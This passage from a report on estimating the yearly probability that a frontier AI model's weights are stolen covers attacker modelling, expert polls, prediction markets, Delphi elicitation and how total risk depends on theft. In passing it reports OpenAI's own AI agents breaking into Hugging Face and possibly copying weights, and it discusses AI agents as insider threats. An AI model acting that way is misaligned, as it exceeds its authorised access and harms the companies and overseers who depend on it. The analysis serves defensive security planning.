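Past success rates can even rank attacks in the wrong order. Brown and Cox imagine records in which attack A succeeded 46% of the time and attack B 11%, even though B worked about twice as often as A among both skilled and unskilled attackers. A had the higher overall rate because skilled attackers had mostly used A and unskilled ones had mostly used B. Estimating each class of attacker separately, as in the table at the start of this section, protects against this particular mistake.

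The US National Research Council took a similar view in 2008, when it reviewed a government assessment of bioterrorism risk that relied on experts' probabilities for terrorists' decisions. It concluded that the probability of an adversary choosing a course of action should be "an output of analysis, not an input", and advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until this and other faults were corrected. The council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) added that fixed probabilities overstate the benefit of a defence if attackers switch to another target, and understate it if attackers give up.

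One reply is to model the thief's choice as a game. Suppose a developer expects 80% of attempts to come through its cloud host and 20% through its staff. An attempt on either route succeeds 10% of the time if the developer spends nothing on defending it, 5% if it spends half its budget there and 2% if it spends the whole budget. If the 80/20 split stayed fixed, spending everything on the host would be better than dividing the budget evenly, because the average success rate would be 3.6% instead of 5%. But a thief who notices that the staff route is undefended will use it and succeed 10% of the time. Dividing the budget evenly keeps the rate at 5% whichever route the thief takes.

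A game model can also include deterrence. If a state values a model at $1 billion and an OC4 operation costs $10 million, an attempt is worthwhile whenever its chance of success is above 1%. Cutting that chance from 5% to 2% would not discourage such a state, but cutting it to 0.5% could end the attempts. However, nobody outside the state knows how much it values the model. The National Research Council also found that full game models were not yet ready for problems of realistic complexity and that their assumptions were open to question.

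Another reply is to keep the disputed choice out of the calculation and give p separately for each scenario. In the worked example, p is 13% if no state makes a top-priority attempt and 57% if one does. The 26% is the average of the two, weighted by the 30% chance of an attempt. Sometimes the developer can decide without the average. With a risk limit of 0.3% a year and an open risk of 2%, the largest tolerable p was 10.5%. Both scenarios exceed it, so the developer needs better security whether the chance of a top-priority attempt is 30% or 3%. Brown and Cox themselves recommend something similar. They would consider every probability consistent with what the defender knows and choose the defence whose worst case is least bad.

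A third reply is that p expresses how strongly an informed person should expect a theft, given what that person knows, and isn't meant to describe a random process. A chess player's next move isn't random, but an opponent can reasonably think one move more likely than another. Brown and Cox answer that such estimates may be "worse than useless" when the attacker knows things that the analyst doesn't.

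That answer is strongest for deciding where to put defences, as in most of their examples. A developer that wants to know whether its total risk is acceptable has an easier task, because it only needs the chance that some route works, not which one. It can allow for a thief who scouts and waits by using the success rate of the weakest route instead of the average. It also has to estimate p again after every major change in security, since thieves will respond to the change. The estimate is still hard to check. The 2010 review quotes JASON, a group that advises the Defense Department, as saying that nobody can validate models of rare events that have never happened. JASON recommended working on smaller pieces that people can test, and the chance that a particular kind of attacker gets past a particular defence is one of them.

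### AI that finds software flaws

AI is changing both the number of attempts and their chance of success. Meserole traces how quickly it has learned to find software flaws. In summer 2024, an AI system in a US government contest found and fixed one flaw in a widely used database program. In spring 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used leading models to find 15 previously unknown flaws, and a Google system found about 20 that summer. Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands by April 2026. It was also the first model to complete every task on CyBench, a common test of hacking ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has got through a complex simulated network built by the UK's AI Security Institute.

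According to Meserole, groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have already used AI agents at many stages of an attack, from scouting a target to copying out its data. Criminals with little skill have sold ransomware that AI wrote for them. In RAND's terms, an attacker with an OC2 budget may now have some of the abilities of OC3. RAND's scores predate all of this, and RAND warned at the time that seven of its 38 attack methods, including deceiving staff, could change very rapidly.

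If cheaper attacks raised the number of OC3-level attempts in the worked example from four a year to 20, p would rise from 26% to 37%. But developers have the same AI tools, and if they used them to find and fix enough flaws to halve the success rate of OC3 and OC4 attempts, p would fall back to 27%, even with no improvement against an OC5 operation.

Which effect is larger depends partly on who gets the best models first. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber give them to selected defenders. A leading developer can also use models it hasn't released to search its own systems for vulnerabilities, but its suppliers and hosts often can't. Meserole expects organisations with few resources to be hit hardest, because AI makes it worthwhile to attack targets that skilled hackers used to ignore. A developer's weights may therefore become harder to steal from its own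 servers but easier to steal from wherever else copies are held.

AI could also make red-team tests cheap enough to run hundreds of them. But a developer should be careful about counting 299 failed attempts by one model as 299 independent tests. A model that misses a flaw once will probably miss it again, and a thief using a different model might find it.

Finding flaws in software does less to stop spies and burglars. Physical access and human intelligence account for 12 of RAND's 38 methods, and a thief who can no longer get in through the network may use those instead. AI may even add to the number of insiders. Thiergart argues that developers should treat their own AI systems as a new kind of insider threat, and an outsider who took control of an AI agent with access to the weights would gain an insider's access. A developer could add its agents to the 50 employees in the earlier calculation,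 but 1,000 agents running on the same model would not count as 1,000 independent insiders, because a trick that works on one would probably work on all of them.

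## Estimating theft from expert judgement and forecasts

Past cases and red-team tests don't show how often a state will try to steal a developer's weights, or how well its best hackers would do. Analysts usually fill such gaps by asking specialists, who may know of attacks that never became public and can allow for recent changes. But most published judgements on weight theft concern something slightly different from the probability of theft, p.

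### The AI 2027 security forecast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over most AI research by the end of 2027. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, describes a theft within this scenario, in which China steals the leading US company's best model in early 2027, but gives no probability for it.

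The supplement includes anonymous polls from two AI security workshops. At the first, in Berkeley in November 2024, 27 of 30 participants responded to the statement that a state would "most likely" steal frontier weights from a US company before 2030. Twenty-one agreed, four were neutral and two disagreed.

The 78% figure is the share of the 27 people who thought theft was more likely than not, rather than an estimate of the probability of theft. If all 27 had put the chance at 51%, the share would have been 100%.

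The poll gives a rough minimum for the probability of theft implied by the answers of people who agreed. A 50% chance over the five years or so to 2030 is about 13% a year for all US companies together. If five companies were equally exposed, each would have about a 2.7% chance of theft a year, a little below the Jeffreys estimate of 3.3% from the record of no thefts. For someone who agreed because they thought theft was 90% likely, the yearly figure would be 8.6% per company.

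The second workshop, held online in January 2025, had only ten participants, but they gave probabilities. On average, they gave a 51% chance that a group of 200 top researchers in a US government AI project would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the government chose the researchers to avoid this. For a Chinese project, they gave 32%. They also gave a 46.9% chance that if a state stole frontier weights in 2027, the US government would find out within a month. That is higher than the 30% used earlier as an example of the share of thefts that become public, but a government can know about a theft for years without announcing it.

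Dean adjusted some of these answers to fit the scenario. Dean raised the 46.9% slightly, and in the story the government does find out within a month. Participants gave a 41.5% chance that Stargate (a planned group of very large data centres) or a cluster of similar size would reach SL5 before 2028, and in the story the leading US company reaches it by the end of 2027. A scenario has to pick one outcome, so readers can't recover the probabilities from the plot.

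Dean also assumes that some employees with access to the leading company's secrets are leaking them to the other side, as spies or under coercion. The share is 0.5% at the end of 2024 and 1% at the end of 2026, or five people out of 1,000 and then 20 out of 2,000. The starting figure draws on the Manhattan Project spies and is roughly consistent with the second poll. If each of 200 researchers had an independent 0.5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one was compromised would be 63%. The poll's 51% corresponds to a chance of about 0.36% per researcher.

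These employees leak ideas, which is much easier than copying several terabytes. In the earlier example of insider theft, 50 employees could reach the weights. If each has a 0.5% chance of being compromised, there is a 22% chance that at least one is. If a compromised employee had a one-in-ten chance of getting a full copy out within a year, this route would contribute about 2.5% to p. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, and the polls had no question about it.

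*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. If the theft were delayed in proportion, it would move from early 2027 to early 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo's own timelines lengthened during 2025 and then shortened in 2026, by roughly a year and a half in the April update alone, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. The AI Futures Project's list of posts up to early October 2026 includes several timeline updates but no new security forecast.

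Theft may not follow the general pace anyway. *AI 2027 Tracker*, an outside comparison of the scenario with events, finds that most predictions about AI's abilities are coming true later than forecast, while those about security are coming true earlier. The scenario has AI finding software flaws on a large scale in early 2027, and Claude Mythos Preview did so about a year sooner. Dean's forecast of the defences has held up fairly well so far. It put the leading US company at 2.7 on a version of RAND's scale in December 2025 and at 3.3 in December 2026. The *Financial Times* story of 4 December 2026 on security reviews at OpenAI and Anthropic placed both companies at or just below 3.

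### Probabilities inside definitions

In Dean's version of RAND's scale, a company reaches a given level if it has a 95% chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing its weights in an attempt lasting less than two months. This is strong protection against one attempt, but an attacker who fails can try again. Six attempts fit into a year. A company that only just met the definition would have a 74% chance (0.95^6) of stopping all six, and so a 26% chance of losing its weights that year.

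People who discuss AI security also use looser terms such as "state-proof". One online commenter used it to mean an 80–90% chance that a top-priority Chinese effort would fail to steal the weights over two years, and thought this was roughly what RAND meant by SL5. Dean's top level is also a version of SL5, but the two definitions allow very different chances of theft. The next table converts both to the same periods, assuming that the attacker keeps trying and the risk stays constant.

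| Standard, if a company only just meets it | Chance of theft in two months | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% success against each two-month attempt | 5% | 26% | 46% |
| 80% success over two years | 1.8% | 10.6% | 20% |
| 90% success over two years | 0.9% | 5.1% | 10% |

In the earlier example with a risk limit of 0.3%, p could be at most 10.5%. A company facing a persistent attacker could truthfully claim the top level on Dean's scale and still have a p far above 10.5%.

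The 26% assumes the attempts are independent. If they all depend on the same unnoticed hole in the defences, six attempts may succeed barely more often than one. The definition is therefore compatible with anything from 5% to 26% a year under constant attack, and with close to zero if nobody in that class of attacker tries. The two-month limit suits a scenario in which AI improves so fast that a stolen model is soon out of date, but it is too short for RAND's OC5 operations, which can last several years.

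In the same exchange, someone who had worked in formal security replied that no realistic measures could protect a file in active use to that standard for two years. If the first person had not given a number, the two might have gone on agreeing that companies need "state-proof" security. A developer that describes its security as "robust" or "strong" could likewise help readers see whether they disagree by stating the probability of theft, the class of attacker and the period.

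### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people buy shares that pay out if an event happens. The price of a share that pays $1 can serve as an estimate of the event's probability, since anyone who thinks the price is wrong can trade to try to profit. This works best with many informed traders and real money, which markets on weight theft have lacked.

Around May 2026, a Manifold market put the probability at 41% that a leading AI developer would disclose by the end of the year that hackers had stolen a model's weights. Manifold uses play money, and the market had 36 traders and a volume of about 1,800 units. An automated trader that estimated the probability at 18% moved the price from 43.3% to 39.6% with a single order of 78 units. Another automated trader had earlier estimated it at about 25%, when the price was near 54%.

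Even with more trading, the market's price wouldn't be an estimate of p under the same rules. The market resolves to "yes" if Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses a cyberattack and believes that someone stole the weights of a proprietary model. That excludes any theft that the company doesn't notice or disclose, and probably theft by an employee who takes a copy. The rules are also broader than p in some ways, because they cover four companies and would count an attack from 2024 that a company disclosed in late 2026.

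The probability of a publicly disclosed theft can be much lower than the probability of a theft. If each of the four companies had a 5% chance of theft in a year and 30% of thefts became public within that year, the chance of a disclosure would be only 6%. At the same 30% disclosure rate, a 41% chance of disclosure within a year would imply a theft probability of about 41% for each company. That is so far above most other estimates that thin trading seems a better explanation for the price.

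Another Manifold market requires public attribution as well as theft. The probability that an authoritative source will publicly blame Russian actors for a theft of frontier weights before 2030 was at 50%, with three traders and a volume of 107 units. The market resolves "yes" only if the model took more than 10^26 computing operations to train and its developer has annual revenue above $500 million. A government, the victim, a large security firm or a major news investigation must also name Russian actors specifically. Describing the thieves only as "state-sponsored" isn't enough, and a denial by the victim weighs heavily against a "yes".

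Suppose Russia had a 10% chance of stealing such a model, the theft had a 30% chance of being discovered, and investigators then had a 50% chance of publicly naming Russia. The correct price would be 1.5%, the chance that all three happen. Anyone who used that price as the probability of Russian theft would underestimate it by a factor of almost seven.

Metaculus, a site that combines forecasts without trading, has a narrower question about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own models. It is about whether anyone will confirm by the end of 2026 that the AI agents also copied out some of OpenAI's weights. It had 14 forecasters and stood at 7% in about September. This is also a forecast about confirmation, which could take a long time. The agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its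 models* (2026), and investigators would have to work out exactly what they copied.

Another Metaculus question is worded most closely to weight theft as defined here. It asks whether someone will steal or leak the weights of any frontier developer's AI system before 2030. The company doesn't have to announce the theft and nobody has to name a culprit, though in practice somebody has to learn of the theft before the question can resolve to "yes". The question covers all of these developers' AI systems, so the leak of a minor model would count. An early version had only six forecasters.

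With so few traders, a market's price can change a lot for no obvious reason. Manifold's *Will AlphaFold 3 weights be leaked by 2025-01-31?* was about Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, which researchers could get on request if they agreed not to share it. The market's probability of a leak was 75% when it had four traders and 11% after two more joined.

### How to ask experts for p

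Structured elicitation, a way of getting probabilities from specialists, avoids many of these problems. Its best-known form is the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the procedure. Experts read the same briefing and give their estimates and reasons separately. An organiser circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers, usually over several rounds. Keeping the first round separate stops a confident or senior participant from setting everyone else's answer.

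For weight theft, the question should match p in the formula. One version would be: "What is the chance that between 1 January and 31 December 2027, someone without authorisation obtains a complete and usable copy of the weights of this company's most capable model, whether or not anyone finds out?" The last clause matters most because the market questions lack it. The briefing could include how many employees can access the weights, which hosts hold copies and how far red teams have got.

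The organiser can also split the question into parts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a method for doing this, which the organisation SaferAI developed mainly for cyberattacks that use AI. It has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage from a successful attack.
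3. Estimate these values for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Pick measurable indicators of how much AI could help, such as scores on hacking tests.
5. Ask experts how the values would change if attackers had AI with a given score.
6. Combine everything into a distribution of total risk.

The first three factors in step 2 are enough to estimate p. The damage belongs in the open risk, R_o. Steps 3 to 5 let the organiser keep the estimate current by looking up the answer for a higher score when a better hacking model comes out.

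Murray and colleagues ask experts for a most likely value and a range for each factor, then have them discuss their answers before giving a second set. SaferAI tried the method on one ransomware scenario with nine cybersecurity experts, which took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. A company that has spent tens of millions of dollars training a model can afford that.

The experts' estimates of p eventually have to be combined into one number. If five experts put p at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%, the median is 5% and the mean is 11.6%, more than twice as high. The mean has one technical advantage here. Total risk, R_c + p(R_o − R_c), is linear in p, so using the mean of p gives the same result as averaging the experts' totals. But a single extreme answer can dominate the mean. In this example the 40% answer accounts for more than two-thirds of it, and a careful organiser would find out why that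 expert's estimate was so high before publishing the mean. The organiser can also easily report all five answers.

### Detailed questions or one broad question

Experts told SaferAI that narrow questions were easier to think about, and they agreed with each other more on those questions. A critic of the method argued in an online discussion that this agreement is misleading. If experts agree on every part but disagree on the total, they disagree about how the parts combine, and that disagreement disappears when the organiser alone decides the structure. The critic would rather ask experts directly about the outcome, so that they can allow for things the organiser left out, such as the possibility that the number of attacks might rise sharply once attacks became profitable.

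This objection is serious for weight theft, as a small calculation shows. Let a developer face either 2 or 20 attempts by states next year, each with a success rate of either 0.5% or 5%. Nobody knows which values are right. The chance of theft for each combination is:

| | 0.5% success per attempt | 5% success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 attempts | 1% | 9.8% |
| 20 attempts | 9.5% | 64% |

If the number of attempts is independent of the success rate, all four cases are equally likely and p is 21%. But states may try more often when the defences are weak. In the extreme case, only the top-left and bottom-right combinations can happen, and p rises to 33%. If instead the most attractive targets are also the best defended, only the other two combinations remain, and p falls to 10%. Experts could therefore agree on both the number of attempts and the success rate, yet give estimates of p that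 differ by a factor of three.

Murray and colleagues combine their factors with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each factor from the experts' ranges, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. SaferAI's models treat the factors as independent, which corresponds to the 21%. SaferAI acknowledges this limitation. It could add links between the factors, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link, which may be even harder than estimating the factors.

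SaferAI also argues that detailed questions show where the risk comes from. A developer told only that p is 21% cannot tell whether to spend money on its staff or its servers. That is a good reason to ask detailed questions, but not to rely on them alone for the total. An organiser could ask for p first, then for the parts, and then show each expert the total their parts imply. An expert who said 5% but whose parts multiply to 26% would have to revise one or the other, and their explanation might be the most useful result of the exercise.

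### Panels of language models

A Delphi study typically takes three or four months, and by then a frontier developer may have a new model and different security. Lorenz and Fritz tested whether language models could replace the experts. They ran the same kind of procedure with five copies of a model in different professional roles and another as the organiser.

Because nobody knows the true answer to most questions about risk, the researchers first tried the panels on questions with known answers. For each of three tests of hacking ability, they hid one AI system's result and asked a panel to estimate it from the other systems' results. The panels used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, leading models of 2025. The correlation between their estimates and the real scores was 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The estimates missed by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points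 for an average of the other systems' scores. When the researchers removed the names of the systems and the tests, the panels' advantage largely disappeared, which suggests that they had used knowledge of both.

The models' uncertainty ranges were much less accurate, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test. A risk estimate that used such a range for p without adjusting it would probably be too confident.

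Lorenz and Fritz also used panels of models to repeat three studies that had used human experts, two on cyber risk and one on rising sea levels. The panels' estimates agreed with the experts' on most quantities. The largest differences were in forecasts far into the future and in open-ended counts, such as the number of attackers. One persistent gap in a ransomware study came from an ambiguous question, which the researchers discovered by reading the models' reasons. They reworded the question and got consistent answers.

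That last use, testing questions before they go to human experts, looks the most promising for weight theft. A developer could run its questions past a panel of models in an afternoon and fix any that readers might interpret in two ways before paying the experts. A panel's own estimate of p is harder to trust. Models can predict hidden test scores by reasoning from similar results, but there are no successful thefts of leading closed models on record. The number of attempts is also an open-ended count, the kind of quantity on which the panels and the humans differed. Five roles played by one model share that model's blind spots, and a model trained on public text hasn't learned what intelligence services keep secret.

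### How far to trust the forecasters

Forecasts about AI have been both too high and too low. In a survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo describe, participants expected AI to score 88% on a leading test of software engineering by the end of 2025, but the best result was 81%. The same participants underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. In the laboratory trial with novices, forecasters greatly overestimated how much AI would help.

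Knowing the subject didn't necessarily make people better forecasters. Parry and colleagues identified the 15 participants who had predicted that trial best. Ten were generalist forecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists, although virologists made up 17 of the 77 participants. The groups were small, so the ranking could be partly luck. Still, the result is a reason to include some people with good forecasting records alongside security specialists in any panel on theft.

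Forecasts about model weights have hardly been tested. Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022) asked whether a leak or hack would release a large Meta model before 2023. The 57 forecasters gave it 1%, and it didn't happen. Two months after the deadline, someone leaked Meta's next major language model, LLaMA. The single "no" is weak evidence for the 1% estimate, because a "no" would have been almost as likely if the true chance had been 20%.

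Theft also differs from most forecasting subjects because the best evidence is secret, and different people hold different parts of it. A developer's security staff know its weaknesses and past incidents. Intelligence officers may know which companies foreign states are targeting. Most workshop participants and market traders know neither. Someone with a security clearance could give a panel a probability without giving reasons, but then the other experts couldn't judge whether to adjust their own estimates towards it, and the feedback round would be much less useful.

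Prediction markets can sometimes reveal secrets, because people who know them can profit by betting. *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* (Drew) reports that in December 2025 four accounts made more than $13,000 between them by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by a certain date. But many employees know about an upcoming release, while very few people would know about a theft. Betting on a theft could also expose an investigation or end a career, so a low market price is weak evidence that no theft has happened.

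The workshop polls also have a selection problem, because people who think states will steal AI models have more reason to work on AI security and attend a workshop about it. If they were three times as likely to attend as other security professionals, the 78% who agreed in Berkeley would correspond to only 54% of the profession. Even without this bias, a sample of 27 gives a margin of error from about 59% to 89%. Developers' staff may instead give estimates that are too low, since a high estimate reflects badly on their work.

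An organiser can reduce this bias by recruiting people from banks, defence contractors and cloud companies who have no stake in the argument about AI. The organiser could also include some questions whose answers will soon be known. For example, a developer could ask each expert to predict how far the next red team will get into its network, run the test, and give more weight to the experts whose predictions were closest.

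## How much the total depends on the theft estimate

The methods in the last three sections estimate the theft probability, p, at about 3% to 30% a year. This tenfold disagreement can change a model's total risk very little or almost tenfold, depending on how much more dangerous the model becomes once someone steals it.

### The ratio of open to closed risk

The total risk is R = R_c + p(R_o − R_c), where R_c is the closed risk and R_o the open risk. Taking R_c out as a common factor gives:

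R = R_c × [1 + p(R_o/R_c − 1)]

The part in square brackets is the number by which theft multiplies the closed risk. It depends only on p and the ratio R_o/R_c.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey puts the yearly chance of a major epidemic at 0.4% with precautions and 1.25% without them. If we use these figures for now as R_c and R_o, which differ by a factor of about 3, the total is 0.41% when p is 1% and 0.83% when p is 50%. Making theft 50 times as likely therefore only doubles the risk.

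Suppose the developer has much better safeguards, so that R_c is 0.01% while R_o is still 1.25%. R_o is then 125 times R_c, and the same change in p raises the total from 0.022% to 0.63%, a factor of 28.

The next table shows what happens across the narrower range from 3% to 30%.

| R_o/R_c | Total if p is 3% | Total if p is 30% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.03 × R_c | 1.3 × R_c | 1.3 times |
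| 3.125 | 1.06 × R_c | 1.6 × R_c | 1.5 times |
| 20 | 1.6 × R_c | 6.7 × R_c | 4.3 times |
| 125 | 4.7 × R_c | 38 × R_c | 8.1 times |
| 1,000 | 31 × R_c | 301 × R_c | 9.7 times |

When the ratio is low, the total is mostly R_c, so a bad estimate of p has little effect on it. When the ratio is high, the total is close to pR_o, so an estimate of p that is three times too low makes the total almost three times too low.

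Better safeguards on the closed model raise the ratio, so they also make the total depend more on weight security. With p at 5%, theft accounts for 14% of the total when R_c is 0.4% and 87% when R_c is 0.01%. The safeguards are still worth having because they cut the total from 0.44% to 0.07%, but even perfect safeguards couldn't bring it below pR_o, which is 0.06%. When R_c is as low as 0.01%, a claim that the model is safe depends mostly on nobody stealing it, and *AI Security Priorities* ranks protecting weights from the strongest attackers among the hardest problems in AI security.

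The opposite case, in which theft hardly matters because safeguards are weak, may be common today. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models of cyberattacks, assuming in each that the attacker has full use of the AI. They considered multiplying the risk by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access, but didn't because people could still get around the safeguards on leading AI models. They expect this factor to matter more as safeguards improve.

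The theft estimate affects the total more when the safeguards on the developer's service are strong. If an attacker has a 90% chance of defeating those safeguards, an independent 5% chance of getting a stolen copy raises the chance of unrestricted access only to 90.5%. If the attacker has a 1% chance of defeating them, the same 5% chance of getting a stolen copy raises the chance of unrestricted access from 1% to about 6%.

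The ratio also depends on who steals the weights. In the earlier example of a biological attack, R_o was 2% for a public leak but averaged 0.54% over all thefts, because most of the thieves were states that kept the weights secret. With R_c at 0.1%, the average gives a ratio of 5.4, compared with 20 for a public leak.

### Subtracting the risk without AI

Both survey figures include epidemics that would happen without any help from AI. The median expert's baseline of 0.3% can serve as an estimate of that risk, although it was a forecast for 2028 and may already include some help from AI. Subtracting it leaves an added risk of 0.1% if the weights are secure and 0.95% if they are stolen.

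Counting only the risk that AI adds raises the ratio from about 3 to 9.5 and lowers the break-even theft probability from 24% to 9.5%. Theft adds the same amount either way, 0.85 percentage points times p, the probability of theft. If p is 5%, theft adds about 0.04 points, which is small next to the full risk of 0.4% but is 43% of the 0.1% that AI adds. A government planning for epidemics needs the full figures, while a developer judging its own model should use the added risk.

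The subtraction makes the result more sensitive to small changes in the estimates, because 0.1% is the difference between two similar numbers. If the experts had said 0.35% instead of 0.4%, the closed added risk would be 0.05% and the break-even p would be 5%. Both numbers are also medians, and their difference isn't necessarily the difference a typical expert had in mind.

There are better reasons to treat these figures as an illustration of how the formula behaves rather than an estimate of how much risk theft adds. The 0.4% depends partly on the screening of DNA orders, which would still be in place after a theft. Nobody can check the forecasts against past attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes the inputs to biological risk models as "structured expert priors", meaning organised opinion rather than measurements.

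*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points and also helped them plan attacks. The increase is equivalent to 12,000 expected deaths a year.

Suppose a developer's safeguards blocked all of that help and a public leak released all of it. The model would add no risk while its weights stayed private, so theft would account for all of the added risk at any value of p. A 5% chance of a leak would mean 600 expected deaths a year, and a 10% chance would mean 1,200.

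### Uncertainty about p

An analyst who is unsure of p can use its mean to calculate the expected total, as with a panel of experts who disagree. This works if p is independent of R_c and R_o, meaning that learning one wouldn't change the estimates of the others. An analyst who thinks p is equally likely to be 2% or 18% then gets the same expected total as one who is certain it is 10%.

The mean theft probability is often higher than an analyst's best guess. Suppose the median is 5%, with a 90% range from 1% to 25%, a factor of five either way. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that people judge in multiples, the mean is 8.1%. In the main example, with R_c at 0.1% and R_o at 2%, the expected total is then 0.25%, compared with 0.195% using the median.

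A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, so a wide one includes probabilities above 100%. The NASA paper *Accounting for Point Estimate Uncertainty in Space Systems Reliability & Risk Analysis* (Collier and Reistle, 2024) shows that discarding these values can distort the result. In its example, discarding them lowers the mean from 50% to 33%. A distribution that stays between 0% and 100%, such as the beta distribution, avoids the problem.

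Averaging can also go wrong when the uncertain quantity is the theft rate instead of p. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.38 thefts a year, its mean is 0.2. Using that mean for a five-year period gives p = 63%, but calculating p for each rate and then averaging gives 47%. The high rate can't push p above 100%, however many thefts it implies. The gap is small over one year, 18% compared with 17%. Collier and Reistle describe the same effect for equipment on long space missions.

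A regulator might want to know both the expected total and the chance that p is dangerously high, because the expected total doesn't show that chance. With the earlier risk limit of 0.3%, the largest tolerable p was 10.5%. The analyst with a median of 5% and a mean of 8.1% would find the expected total within the limit, but would also think there was a 22% chance that p was above 10.5%.

### When dangerous models attract better thieves

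Assuming that p and R_o are independent is convenient but hard to defend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that closed models are attractive targets partly because they tend to be more capable than open-weight ones, so the abilities that raise R_o can also raise p. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, says that most current models of AI risk assume independence and that this is "rarely justified".

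Suppose a developer doesn't yet know how dangerous its next model will be, and two cases are equally likely. In one, the model is very dangerous and top spies want it, so p is 20% and R_o is 10%. In the other, p is 2% and R_o is 1%. The theft term, pR_o, is 2% in the first case and 0.02% in the second, for an average of 1.01%. Multiplying the average p of 11% by the average R_o of 5.5% gives only 0.61%.

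The error can also go the other way. If the developer protected its dangerous models much better, p might be 2% when R_o is 10% and 20% when R_o is 1%. The averages would be the same as before, but the theft term would be 0.2% in both cases. So two developers with the same averages could have theft terms that differ by a factor of five, depending on whether security improves as the model's abilities grow.

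In an engineering example from Collier and Reistle, two parts each have an uncertain failure probability with a mean of 10%. If the two probabilities are independent, the chance that both parts fail is 1%. If they are always equal, because the parts are of the same kind, the chance is 2.6%.

Jackson and colleagues warn that the number of possible links between inputs grows quickly. A model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be linked, and one with ten inputs has 45. Estimating the strength of each link can add more uncertainty than it removes. The theft formula has only three inputs, and so three pairs. The link between R_c and R_o doesn't affect the expected total because the formula never multiplies them together. An analyst can usually handle the other two pairs by calculating the total for a few cases and averaging the results, as above.

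That works less well when people react to the estimate itself. A developer that announces a very high R_o tells thieves that its model is worth stealing, which could raise p. It may also tighten security because of the result, which would lower p. The National Research Council concluded in its review of terrorism risk that an analyst can in principle allow for linked factors, but that a simple product can't represent feedback between them. Cox (2009) likewise lists failure to adjust for correlations as one of the basic limits of formulas that multiply threat, vulnerability and consequence.

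Some links come from a shared cause. An employee with enough access could copy the weights and also weaken the safeguards on the developer's service, for example by exempting certain accounts from the classifiers. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the developer has such an employee. With such an employee, p is 50% and R_c is 1%. Without one, p is 4% and R_c is 0.1%. R_o is 2% in both cases.

Leaving the insider out of the estimate gives a total of 0.176%. Counting the insider only as a possible thief raises it to 0.193%, and also counting the damage the insider could do to the safeguards raises it to 0.202%. The team that tests safeguards and the team that guards the weights could each overlook the insider, which would make both their estimates too low. A rushed launch could have a similar effect on both estimates by cutting short the safeguard tests and the security work.

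Overlap between the two failures slightly lowers the chance that someone gets the model without working safeguards, because either failure is enough on its own. If each has a 5% chance and they are independent, the chance of at least one is 9.75%. If each still has a 5% chance but they happen together 2% of the time, it is 8%.

### When a better estimate would change a decision

Brown and Cox point out that information has no value if it can't change a decision. In their example, a terrorist chooses between attack A, with a 30% chance of success, and attack B, with a 60% chance. Research that revised A's chance to 25% or 35%, and B's to 40% or 80%, would make the forecasts more accurate. But the attacker would still choose B, so the defender would still defend against B.

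The same test applies to p. If the largest tolerable p is 10.5% and every reasonable estimate for a developer lies between 1% and 8%, the developer is within its limit. If the estimates run from 12% to 40%, it needs better security. Further study of p is useful for this decision only if the range of estimates includes 10.5%.

Assigning dollar values to the outcomes shows how much that study is worth. Suppose the harm would cost $50 billion, R_c is 0.1% and R_o is 2%. Each percentage point of p then adds $9.5 million to the expected annual cost. A security upgrade that halves p and costs $100 million a year pays for itself if p is above 21%. The developer thinks p is equally likely to be 3% or 30%.

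At the mean of 16.5%, the upgrade saves an expected $78 million, which is less than its $100 million cost, so the developer would not buy it. If a perfect study showed that p was 30%, the upgrade would save $142.5 million, and buying it would leave the developer $42.5 million better off. There is a 50% chance of that result, so the study is worth about $21 million. A red-team test would be worth less, because its results would leave some doubt about p.

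If the harm would cost $500 billion instead, the upgrade pays for itself whenever p is above 2.1%. The developer should then buy it whether p is 3% or 30%, so the study would not change the decision. Higher stakes can make a precise estimate of p less useful, because the upgrade is worth buying even at the low end of the range.

A developer may also have to choose between improving its safeguards and improving its security. Suppose the same money would halve either R_c or p. Halving p lowers the total more if p is above R_c/R_o, and halving R_c lowers it more if p is below that. The best choice across the 3% to 30% range depends on the ratio again:

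- With R_c at 0.01% and R_o at 1.25%, the dividing line is 0.8%, so security is the better investment throughout the range.
- With the added risks from the survey, 0.1% and 0.95%, the line is about 11%, so the developer needs a better estimate of p.
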